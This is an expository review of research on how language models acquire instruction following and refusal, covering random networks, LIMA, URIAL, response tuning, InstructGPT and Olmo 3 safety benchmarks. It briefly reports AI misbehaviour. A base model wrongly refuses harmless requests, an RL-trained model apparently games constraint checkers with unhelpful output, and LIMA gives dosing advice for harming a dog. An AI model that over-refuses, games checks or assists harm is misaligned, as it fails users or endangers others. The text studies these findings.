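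The untrained networks' bias toward certain tokens also comes from their architecture, but the random seed determines which tokens. In 76 of 100 random networks, Li and colleagues could identify the most favoured token using only the direction that the network's internal vectors shared.

### Random features and reservoirs

The idea that random layers can be useful is older than transformers. Zhong and Andreas trace it to image recognition, where Kevin Jarrett and colleagues found in 2009 that a simple classifier on top of one random layer could compete with a fully trained network. The random layer computes many combinations of neighbouring pixels, and some of them help tell objects apart.

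Reservoir computing applies the same idea to sequences. As *An introduction to reservoir computing* (2024) explains, a fixed system, the reservoir, updates its state from its previous state and the new input:

$$X(t_i) = f(X(t_{i-1}), u(t_i))$$

Here $X$ is the state, $u$ the input and $f$ a fixed function. Training adjusts only a readout that turns the state into an answer, so one reservoir can serve several tasks with different readouts. Köster and Uchida (2025) used this method to predict text one character at a time in *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model*. Their reservoirs trained and ran faster than transformers but predicted the text less well. Training only a readout failed on modular addition, where the random layers became useful only after their inputs had been adapted to them.

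### Lottery tickets

In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that deleting some of a random network's weights can leave a small subnetwork that, trained alone from its original starting weights, can match the accuracy of the full trained network. They called this the *lottery ticket hypothesis*. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) distinguishes it from the *strong* version, in which the subnetwork works well without any weight training.

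Deleting some of a random network's weights can have the same effect as adjusting them. Suppose a connection needs a weight of 0.5, and the random network has parallel connections with weights of −0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. Keeping only the 0.2 and the 0.3 gives 0.5. Twenty random weights have about a million possible combinations, so at least one will usually add up to something very close to any moderate target.

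Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, searched for such subnetworks with training data. They gave every weight $w_{uv}$, which connects neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, a score $s_{uv}$. The network used only the weights with the highest scores in each layer, and after each batch of images the algorithm updated the scores:

$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v} Z_u w_{uv}$$

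$L$ is the loss, $I_v$ the input to neuron $v$, $Z_u$ the output of neuron $u$ and $\alpha$ the step size. A score rises when its connection would push the next neuron in a direction that lowers the loss, but the weights never change.

A Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million random weights contains a subnetwork, made up of 30% of those weights, that correctly classified 73.3% of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A trained ResNet-34 of about the same size as the subnetwork is equally accurate, while a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. When the researchers kept nearly all the random weights, the output was random.

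The choice of weights therefore contains what the network learned from the images. Specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep can take about 61 million bits. In the network that reached 73.3%, all the weights within a layer had the same size, and only their signs were random. More varied random weights, drawn from a normal distribution, did worse, at 68.0%.

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, make this precise with an effective parameter count, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

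$$p_{\text{eff}} \approx I(m; D) + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ records which weights to keep, $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the number kept, and $I(m; D)$ is the amount of information the mask contains about the data $D$. A mask learned from data acts as an extra set of yes-or-no parameters. This would explain why pruning methods that run before training barely beat random deletion, even though good subnetworks exist.

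Pruning also works for language. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, learned masks that select which weights to keep in transformers whose weights, including the embeddings, were random. The best of these scored 29.45 on German-to-English translation, measured by BLEU, which compares a translation with human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. A fully trained model scored 34.66, and a pruned network with pretrained embeddings and twice the width reached 34.14. But the masks were trained on pairs of translated sentences, so the random network couldn't translate German before pruning.

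Proofs that good subnetworks exist don't show where a behaviour comes from either. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently wide random attention layer very probably contains a subnetwork that approximates any given attention layer with the same input size. They extend the result to transformers without normalisation layers. A large enough random network of this kind would contain an approximation of a model that refuses harmful requests, and also of one that complies with all of them.

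### Why random networks can look interpretable

Sparse autoencoders find clean-looking features even in random networks, and these features appear to be more direct evidence of machinery. To describe thousands of features, researchers use another language model, which reads passages where a feature is active and writes an explanation. A model then uses that explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activate the feature. The more accurate these judgements are, the higher the feature's automated interpretability score.

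Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with their random starting checkpoints and with versions whose trained weights they had replaced with noise of the same mean and variance. The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest models. As a control, they gave each occurrence of a token in the trained model a new random embedding, and scores fell to near chance.

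Most features in the random networks were active on only one or a few tokens, so an explanation such as "the word duck" would predict their activity well. A random network can support such a feature because each token always enters with the same embedding, and the layers preserve some of the differences between embeddings. In the control, a token no longer has the same embedding every time. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, but in random models they didn't. The score measures how well an explanation predicts a feature's activity, so it is weak evidence of how much the network has learned. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

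Tests with labelled concepts distinguish trained networks from random ones better, though not always. In *SAEBench* (2025), simple classifiers recovered the labels with 94% accuracy from the activations of trained Pythia-1B and 84% from those of a random version. The random version probably did this well because the words of a text reveal much about its subject. It scored higher than the trained model on another measure, which checks whether altering a few features affects one concept without disturbing others.

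Autoencoders with random parts can also score well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder is frozen or nearly frozen at random values, all applied to trained language models. The ordinary autoencoders reconstructed the activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons, but detected concepts significantly better in only 21. With only three seeds per version, the comparisons may have missed some real differences.

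### Trained embeddings with random layers

If suitable embeddings are enough to make random layers useful, embeddings from a trained language model might work well. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the trained input embeddings of eight models and replaced the layers with random ones in 156 runs. They fed in 96 long documents and measured how clearly the internal vectors differ between documents and in how many directions they vary within one.

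In the eight trained models, both quantities settled in a middle range. With random layers, the vectors within a document became too similar in 58 runs, the documents became hard to tell apart in 90, and only 8 runs ended mostly in the middle range. Small random weights typically produced the first outcome and large ones the second, so the counts depend on which weight sizes the researchers tried.

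These embeddings had been trained with different layers, whereas Zhong and Andreas trained theirs for the random layers they used. Embeddings that encode a lot about language don't by themselves make random layers behave like trained ones. But Song and colleagues measured how the vectors were arranged, not whether the networks could perform a task. Being in the middle range doesn't prove that a network has been trained either, since Pythia-1.4B's later layers were in it at random initialisation, soon left it, and returned between steps 256 and 512 of 143,000.

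*Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) does the reverse, freezing the embeddings and training the rest of the network. Its main models use embeddings derived from images of the tokens' written characters. A comparison model with embeddings made of random black-and-white pixels still learned to predict text, but more slowly. Training can therefore put information about language into either the layers or the embeddings.

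### Operations without content

Even when random layers can perform an operation, the data determines what it is used for. Suppose a network with frozen random layers has learned addition modulo 199 through its embeddings. If its output vectors are swapped so that the answer $c$ becomes $199 - c$, with 0 unchanged, the network gives the negative of each sum as accurately as it gave the sum before, so the layers did not determine which answers were correct.

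The same applies to refusal. Suppose embedding-only training produced a network that begins its answers to harmful requests with "Sorry" and to harmless ones with "Sure". If the output vectors are separate from the input embeddings, swapping the output vectors for "Sorry" and "Sure" would reverse the openings without changing any layer. The network also needs many associations between words and harm to tell the two kinds of request apart. Most of these are as arbitrary as the number pairs in the memory test, where random layers did worst.

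Instruction following may benefit more from the machinery in an untrained network. Repeating a name from the request or finding the sentence to translate requires copying and lookup, which shallow random networks can support. But a network still needs data to learn that "translate" is a request for a translation. None of these experiments trained a random network on requests and answers, so the benefit for real instructions is extrapolated from much simpler tasks.

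Zhong and Andreas also leave open whether full training gradually develops the mechanisms available in the untrained network into those of the trained model or builds different ones.

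## The view that pretraining teaches instruction following and later training brings it out

The web text used in pretraining contains many questions followed by answers, dish names followed by recipes and exercises followed by solutions. According to the third view, a base model learns from these examples which responses belong to which requests. It still seldom answers a user's question, because other continuations, such as a second question, are more probable. Post-training makes responses more probable but doesn't need to teach the model how to produce them.

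The best-known form of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (here meaning post-training in general) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can already write a forum argument, an exam's answer key or a helpful reply, and post-training teaches it to choose the helpful reply. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to post-train it.

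### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested this prediction by training a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights, using SFT alone, on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, took 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They chose varied requests but kept the responses in the same helpful-assistant style.

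Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new requests. They rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These assistants date from early 2023, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

In a more informative comparison, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 requests with responses. The crowd workers still tended to prefer LIMA. In a test with 7-billion-weight models, fine-tuning on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve the grades ChatGPT gave the responses.

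LIMA also became much better at conversation after training on a few examples. None of its original 1,000 training examples was a conversation, and 15 of its 42 responses in ten test conversations failed to do what the user asked. After the team added 30 conversations to the training set, 1 of 46 responses failed. Zhou and colleagues infer that the model had learned to converse during pretraining. This assumes that 30 conversations are too few to teach the skill from scratch, which is plausible for conversation as a whole but less so for a simple convention, such as referring back to an earlier turn.

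The results for refusal are weaker. In 13 of the 1,000 training examples, the response declined a harmful or offensive request, at least in part. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive requests, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA named a drug and gave guidelines for the dose. It's hard to tell how much the 13 refusals contributed without a version trained on only the other 987 examples.

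Preference comparisons like these can hide a lack of ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging with LIMA's own evaluation prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's response in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. In further tests, formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that, in a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, a little SFT taught the form of an answer and RL improved the reasoning. LIMA's success is therefore better evidence about format than about capabilities.

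### A prompt instead of training

Even 1,000 examples change a model's weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, left the weights alone and used only a prompt, which they called URIAL. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then shows three requests with carefully styled responses. The whole prompt takes 1,011 tokens, and the user's request follows it. OpenAI models graded the responses to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The average grades were:

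| Base model | Request in a plain template | URIAL | Official assistant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Ordinary examples, without the special style or the description of the assistant, raised Llama-2-7B's grade only to 3.18. The base model evidently needed examples of the kind of response the graders would like. URIAL raised the model's safety grade from 1.57 to 4.29, but the prompt itself supplied the policy. It includes a statement that the assistant can refuse, and in one of its three examples, the assistant answers a question about torturing a friend by raising ethical objections and offering other suggestions.

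URIAL works less well outside the original tests. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested it with more base models on MT-Bench, a set of requests with follow-up questions. On the first questions, only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both from the original study, did as well as their official assistant versions. On the follow-ups, the prompted models did significantly worse than the assistants, perhaps because the prompt contains no multi-turn examples.

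Lin and colleagues also measured how much post-training changes individual token choices. They had Llama-2-7B-chat respond to a request, then gave the base model the request and the response up to each position and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", but they also included "sorry" and "cannot", so this post-training visibly changed the model's choices in refusals too.

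The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the base model was always continuing the assistant's text, not its own. An answer is by far the most likely continuation of "Thank you for asking! The". Even so, about 20 tokens in a 250-token response would fall outside the base model's top three, and a single early one can decide whether the text becomes an answer at all. The changes also need not be simple just because there are few of them. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which moves to change, and how, could be very hard.

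### Training on responses without the requests

Hewitt and colleagues looked for the least that post-training has to teach. Their *response tuning* is ordinary SFT, often called instruction tuning, with the place of the request $x$ left empty, so that the model trains on the response $y$ alone:

$$\text{instruction tuning: } -\ln p(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{response tuning: } -\ln p(y \mid \text{empty})$$

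Response tuning trains a model on responses, such as a tiramisu recipe, without the requests for them. The model receives requests only when the researchers test it.

They trained Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, an early OLMo model from February 2024, on LIMA's examples, including the 30 conversations. They used AlpacaEval to compare the response-tuned and base versions of each model with a version that had normal instruction tuning, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons, while the base model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. These are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations below 2 points.

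The result shows that post-training need not teach a model which responses belong to which requests, at least for ordinary requests and this level of quality. Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways the training text could still have conveyed this information. The template labels the speakers "user" and "assistant", and those words might suggest answering. With the meaningless labels A and B, the win rate was still 41.8%. In addition, 99 of the 1,030 responses begin by restating the request. After GPT-4 rewrote those openings, response-tuned OLMo-7B had a win rate of 43.3%.

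To see whether the base model already connects requests with responses, the researchers used a ranking test. They drew two requests at random from the Alpaca dataset, each with its own response, and asked whether the model gives the right response a higher probability than the other one:

$$p(\text{response} \mid \text{request}) > p(\text{other response} \mid \text{request})$$

A model that ignored the request would pass half the time. The Llama-2-7B base model passed 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Instruction tuning did not improve the ranking for either model.

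A base model can rank responses well even if it rarely writes one. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" a base model is 100 times as likely to write another request as the recipe, and 100 times as likely to write the recipe as advice on planting trees. It will nearly always write another request. If response tuning makes every assistant-like text 1,000 times as likely relative to other text, the recipe becomes 10 times as likely as another request and stays 100 times as likely as the advice. The tuning has only added a general preference for responses to the ranking the base model already had.

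However, a model could pass many of the ranking test's comparisons by matching topics, without treating the text as a request, because a tiramisu recipe shares many words with a request for one. Topic matching doesn't explain the win rates as well, because a response on the right topic can still fail to do what the user asked.

These results would be unsurprising if a developer had mixed instruction data into pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues can't rule that out for Llama-2-7B, so they repeated the experiments with OLMo-7B, whose developers didn't intentionally include any instruction-tuning data. Olmo 3, by contrast, saw many answered requests in midtraining. OLMo-7B's web training text may still include question-and-answer pages and stray chatbot conversations.

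*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) independently reports similar results with four newer base models and three datasets. Human raters judged 94% to 99% of the base models' responses unacceptable. After response tuning on LIMA, they judged 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses unacceptable, compared with 7% after instruction tuning. Responses alone can have the same effect in a prompt. When An and colleagues deleted the requests from a version of URIAL, two base models scored about as well as with the full prompt.

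Seeing the requests during training does help a model meet precise demands. On InFoBench, which breaks each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of them as a base model, 69% after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning. One request asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets with semicolons between them. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

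### How narrow the training can be

Response tuning might still work by teaching a model what good responses to many kinds of requests look like. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the same two base models on five narrow datasets, this time with the inputs included. The table gives the resulting models' win rates against the instruction-tuned versions on general requests.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
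|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems wrote ordinary prose when the request called for it. The recipe-tuned model, when asked how the US states got their names, began with a hyphen, as in an ingredient list, but then explained the names. The mathematics-tuned model used the style of its training data mainly for requests that resembled mathematics problems, although many of its other answers also ended with four hash signs and a number, as the training solutions do. Models can therefore show some general instruction following without being tuned on a broad range of good responses. Such tuning still helps, since none of these models came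 close to the 43% from response tuning.

The chess-tuned models, by contrast, answered nearly every request with a chess game, so fine-tuning in the right template is not enough by itself. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that because most chess games begin with one of a few moves, the model learns to open every response that way. The chess dataset also differs from the others in that its inputs were just two player ratings, without a request in words.

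Fine-tuning on ordinary prose can also improve instruction following, depending on the prose's source. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, took 80,000 web texts, cut each at a random point and had GPT-4 Turbo write a new ending. Training on these texts raised Mistral-7B's score on MT-Bench from 3.73 to 7.29 out of 10, higher than the 6.84 scored by the model's first official assistant version. Training on the texts with their original endings lowered the score to 3.57. Llama-2-7B's score rose from 3.88 to 5.12 with GPT-4 Turbo's endings and fell to 3.82 with the original ones.

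The original endings probably had no effect because they repeat the kind of text the base models had already learned to predict. An assistant wrote the new endings, which may share features of its writing, such as clear structure and a definite end. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o to find and remove hidden requests and conversations. In a test with 1,000 texts, this hardly changed the score, from 6.28 to 6.26. GPT-4 graded the responses and might favour text in its own style, but 10,000 endings by Claude 3 Haiku worked about as well as 10,000 by GPT-4 Turbo (6.87 and 6.75).

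However, a model that generally gives clear answers may still not follow exact instructions. After training on 300,000 such texts, Llama-3 8B scored 36.0 on IFEval, while its official assistant version scored 76.1.

### Three hand-written rules

All these methods change weights in ways that are hard to inspect, so a narrow dataset might still teach something complicated. Hewitt and colleagues therefore replaced training with rules they wrote by hand. At every step, each token $w$ in the vocabulary receives a score $r(w, x)$ from the rules, where $x$ is the text so far, and the score adjusts the base model's probability:

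$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}}{\sum_v p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x)\, e^{r(v,x)}}$$

The three rules are:

1. **End the response sooner or later.** The score of the end-of-text token grows steadily with the length of the response. After 100 tokens it is 6, which makes ending about 400 times as likely relative to other tokens.
2. **Adjust 15 tokens, always by the same amounts.** The rule makes eight tokens less likely, including "I", "We", "should" and the symbols that open a new speaker's turn. It makes seven others slightly more likely, mostly symbols for lists and headings.
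3. **Avoid repetition.** A token that has already appeared loses 1.5 points, which makes it about 4.5 times less likely.

Llama-2-7B with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned version, about the same as after the best narrow fine-tuning. Removing the first rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, removing the second lowered it to 16.3%, and removing the third lowered it to 14.3%.

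The rules correct ways in which base models fail. For example, the penalty on the symbols of a new turn makes the model less likely to write further questions. Part of the improvement came from the penalties on "I", "We" and "should", which suppressed mistaken refusals. The Llama-2-7B base model tended to use these words to decline harmless requests.

The rules contain no information about recipes, states or how to answer a question, so whatever connects the response to the request must come from the base model. The published code also applies the repetition penalty to the words of the request, which if anything makes it harder to stay on topic. However, the researchers tuned the rules by hand on 56 other requests, and the resulting answers are uneven. When asked for actors who started on Broadway, the model listed musicals and films. The win rate of 24.4% is also far below that of ordinary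 instruction tuning.

### Learning to refuse from responses alone

An and colleagues tested refusal in the same way. They mixed up to 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses and again left out all the requests. The refusals explained themselves, for example by saying that the assistant can't help with violence towards animals. Another language model then counted refusals on four sets of harmful requests and on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The results with ordinary responses from Alpaca were:

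| Base model | Harmful requests refused, no refusals added | Harmful requests refused, 500 refusals added | Harmless requests refused, 500 refusals added | Harmful requests refused, 500 refusals with their requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 88% | 32% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 62% | 24% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 49% | 12% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 45% | 14% | 90% |

The first four columns describe response-tuned models, and the last describes instruction-tuned ones. All four response-tuned models refused harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, although no training example had shown them what a harmful request looks like. If they had only learned to refuse often, they would have refused both at the same rate. The base models must already have been able to tell many harmful requests from harmless ones, or at least to match a refusal about violence with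 a request about violence.

With Alpaca responses, only Gemma-2-9B refused harmful requests nearly as often after response tuning as after instruction tuning, although An and colleagues describe the refusal rates as approaching those of instruction tuning. The other three models refused far fewer after response tuning than after instruction tuning. OLMo-7B fell in between, refusing 68% of one set of harmful requests after response tuning and 97% after instruction tuning.

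The decision to refuse came largely from the training responses, unlike the ability to recognise harm. With no refusals added to its training data, response-tuned Gemma-2-9B refused 42% of harmful requests when trained on responses from Alpaca, which GPT-4 wrote, but only 19% when trained on responses from Dolly, which people wrote. If the training responses had all been cheerful and compliant, the same ability to match responses with requests would presumably have led the model to help with harmful requests.

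### What "already there" can mean

A base model that wins 2.4% of comparisons doesn't follow instructions well enough to be useful, and raters rejected at least 94% of base-model responses. The claim that "the ability is already there" is therefore false if it means that people can use the ability, so supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis must mean something weaker. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) complain in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the hypothesis has no precise definition, so its supporters and critics often argue about different claims.

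One possible test is whether the model can produce the behaviour at all. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes accessible behaviours more likely from training that makes new behaviours accessible. But "accessible" needs a threshold, because even an untrained network can print a refusal by chance, which doesn't mean it has learned to refuse.

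Another definition is that some change to the model would produce the behaviour, but this is also too easy to satisfy. Deleting the right weights can make even a random network useful, but specifying which weights to delete takes far more information than the three rules, which fit on a page and contain nothing about the requests. A useful definition therefore has to count how much information the change adds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring this by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

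A third option is to test the underlying skill without requiring the model to answer questions. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) did this for keeping track of objects in a story. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2 models' scores by up to 52.4 percentage points when they had to answer questions. It didn't raise their scores on an implicit test of the same skill, where the 1-billion-weight model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. For this skill, the base models' poor answers came from the question format.

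This distinction is harder to apply to instruction following, because responding to a request is the skill in question. Instruction tuning may also change more than format. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that it changes how models process repeated information, and cites earlier work in which it changed models' attention to the words of an instruction. Such changes wouldn't contradict the experiments with responses alone, since a model can use what it learned in pretraining to give a passable answer and still need further training to meet every requirement of a request.

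## The view that post-training adds the behaviour

According to the fourth view, a base model neither follows instructions nor refuses, whatever it knows, and post-training adds both behaviours. Post-training clearly changes how a model responds a great deal, but it is harder to tell how much of the change is behaviour the base model lacked. The most useful evidence comes from models that researchers can test after every stage of training.

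### InstructGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, often treated a request as text to continue. When OpenAI asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it wrote further requests, such as one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT in three steps:

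1. **Imitation.** Contractors wrote good responses to requests, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 such examples.
2. **A reward model.** Contractors ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team trained a second network to predict these rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The team trained the fine-tuned model on about 31,000 prompts to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

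The reward model gives a response $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. The difference between two scores predicts which response a contractor would prefer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

A lead of 2 points, for example, corresponds to a probability of 88%.

Raters preferred InstructGPT's response to GPT-3's in about 85% of comparisons. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was also given a prompt with examples of good responses, so prompting alone narrowed the gap. Raters also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, although the smaller model must know far less. Fine-tuning and RL for the largest model used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. OpenAI described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, so the result fits the pretraining view about as well as this one.

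InstructGPT also shows that a model can learn to follow instructions without learning to refuse. The contractors who labelled its training data prioritised helpfulness to the user. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it usually follows an instruction even when the result could cause harm. When they explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

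### Instruction following in Olmo 3, stage by stage

Ettinger and colleagues report scores for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 after each post-training stage. The scores below are averages over three runs, and higher is better.

| Version | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, after SFT | 77.9 | 30.0 | 43.9 |
| Think, after DPO | 75.9 | 28.3 | 50.6 |
| Think, after RL | 88.2 | 41.6 | 52.1 |
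| Instruct, after SFT | 81.7 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 82.0 | 29.3 | 43.3 |
| Instruct, after RL | 85.6 | 32.3 | 40.9 |

The stages improve different things. DPO nearly doubled the Instruct model's AlpacaEval score, which reflects the general quality of its responses, but hardly changed its ability to meet exact constraints. RL raised both constraint scores in both branches, more so in the Think branch. This is consistent with how RL rewards responses to constraint prompts, where a response receives a reward of 1 if it satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise.

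These scores start after SFT, when the model already follows many instructions. How well it follows them depends on the choice of SFT examples. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an OLMo 2 model on 100,000 worked reasoning examples, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 examples of one other kind added. The reasoning examples alone gave an IFEval score of 35.7. Adding conversations raised it to 48.8, and adding requests with checkable constraints raised it to 70.4. Hewitt and colleagues had found that narrow training data can produce passable general answers, but meeting exact constraints seems to depend much more on training with requests that contain them.

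More RL can keep helping long after SFT. The team ran RL on the 32-billion-weight Think model for 750 steps, then released a second version after 2,300. The IFEval score rose from 89.0 to 93.8 and the IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1. The IFBench gain means the model learned more than how to satisfy the constraint types in its training data. But its score on AlpacaEval, another measure of instruction following, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

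### Harmful requests in Olmo 3, stage by stage

Latif and colleagues tested the same 7-billion-weight models on harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of responses judged unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the responses for the first two columns, and SORRY-Bench's own judge did so for the third.

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
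| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think, after RL | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |

The unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 8.9% after Think SFT, then to 3.0% after Instruct SFT, which starts from the Think SFT model. Both rounds of SFT included safety examples, about 90,000 in the Think data and 110,000 in the Instruct data.

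The different prompt formats for the base model and the later ones could account for part of the fall. Counting nonsense as safe makes the fall look smaller, and 39.0% probably understates how readily the base model would help if it could answer properly. SFT makes a model better at answering, which would raise the unsafe rate if nothing else changed, but the rate after SFT was only 3.0%. That model scores 81.7 on IFEval, so it can answer most requests and must be declining or deflecting harmful ones far more often than the base model did.

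The later changes are smaller, and some are no larger than the variation between runs of the same model. When Latif and colleagues reran the Instruct SFT model with the same settings, its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.9% instead of 3.0%, a difference of about 4 in 436 responses. The final model's rate was also 3.9%. On AILuminate the rerun gave 5.4%, well below the final model's 9.8%, so the final Instruct model probably gives harmful help more often than the SFT model, at least on that benchmark.

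DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, on both sets of prompts and under both judges. One possible reason is that many of the preference pairs favour a strong model's response over a weak model's, whatever the request. If the strong model gave some help with a harmful request and the weak model refused clumsily, DPO would train the model to help. However, the safety scores in the Olmo 3 report, where higher is better, did not fall after DPO. The Instruct model scored 89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 after RL, and the Think model scored 65.8, 67.7 and 70.7 at the same stages.

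The Think branch is less safe than the Instruct branch in both sources. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the branches also differ in their data. For example, the responses to safety prompts in the Think SFT data were generated by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Latif and colleagues cite earlier work that found weaker refusal in models of this type, and a model trained on R1's responses may inherit the weakness.

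### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, which is where Olmo 3 gets most of its refusal examples. The team trained five of them from the same 7-billion-weight base model: four with RL on a single kind of data and one on a mixture. Their unsafe rates, from the same tests, were:

| RL data | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
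| Instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Mixture | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |
| Code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| General requests | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |

All five models have the same pretraining and midtraining, so the 45-point range on SORRY-Bench must come from the RL data, the rewards or the prompt formats. The model trained on general requests gave harmful help more often than the base model. Nonsensical responses can't explain this result, since the judge found substantive help in more than half its responses. A model rewarded for the quality of its chat answers, with no separate reward for declining, will probably answer harmful requests too. InstructGPT's behaviour also suggests that learning to be helpful doesn't by itself produce refusal.

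The model trained on instruction following seems to show the opposite, since its unsafe rate of 10.3% is close to the 8.9% of the Think model after SFT, which had seen about 90,000 safety examples. But its reward came from programs that check constraints, and these don't reward declining a harmful request. The model may have learned to write short or empty text that meets the constraints but is unhelpful. This explanation fits another Olmo 3 experiment, in which RL on IFEval-style prompts alone lowered AlpacaEval scores.

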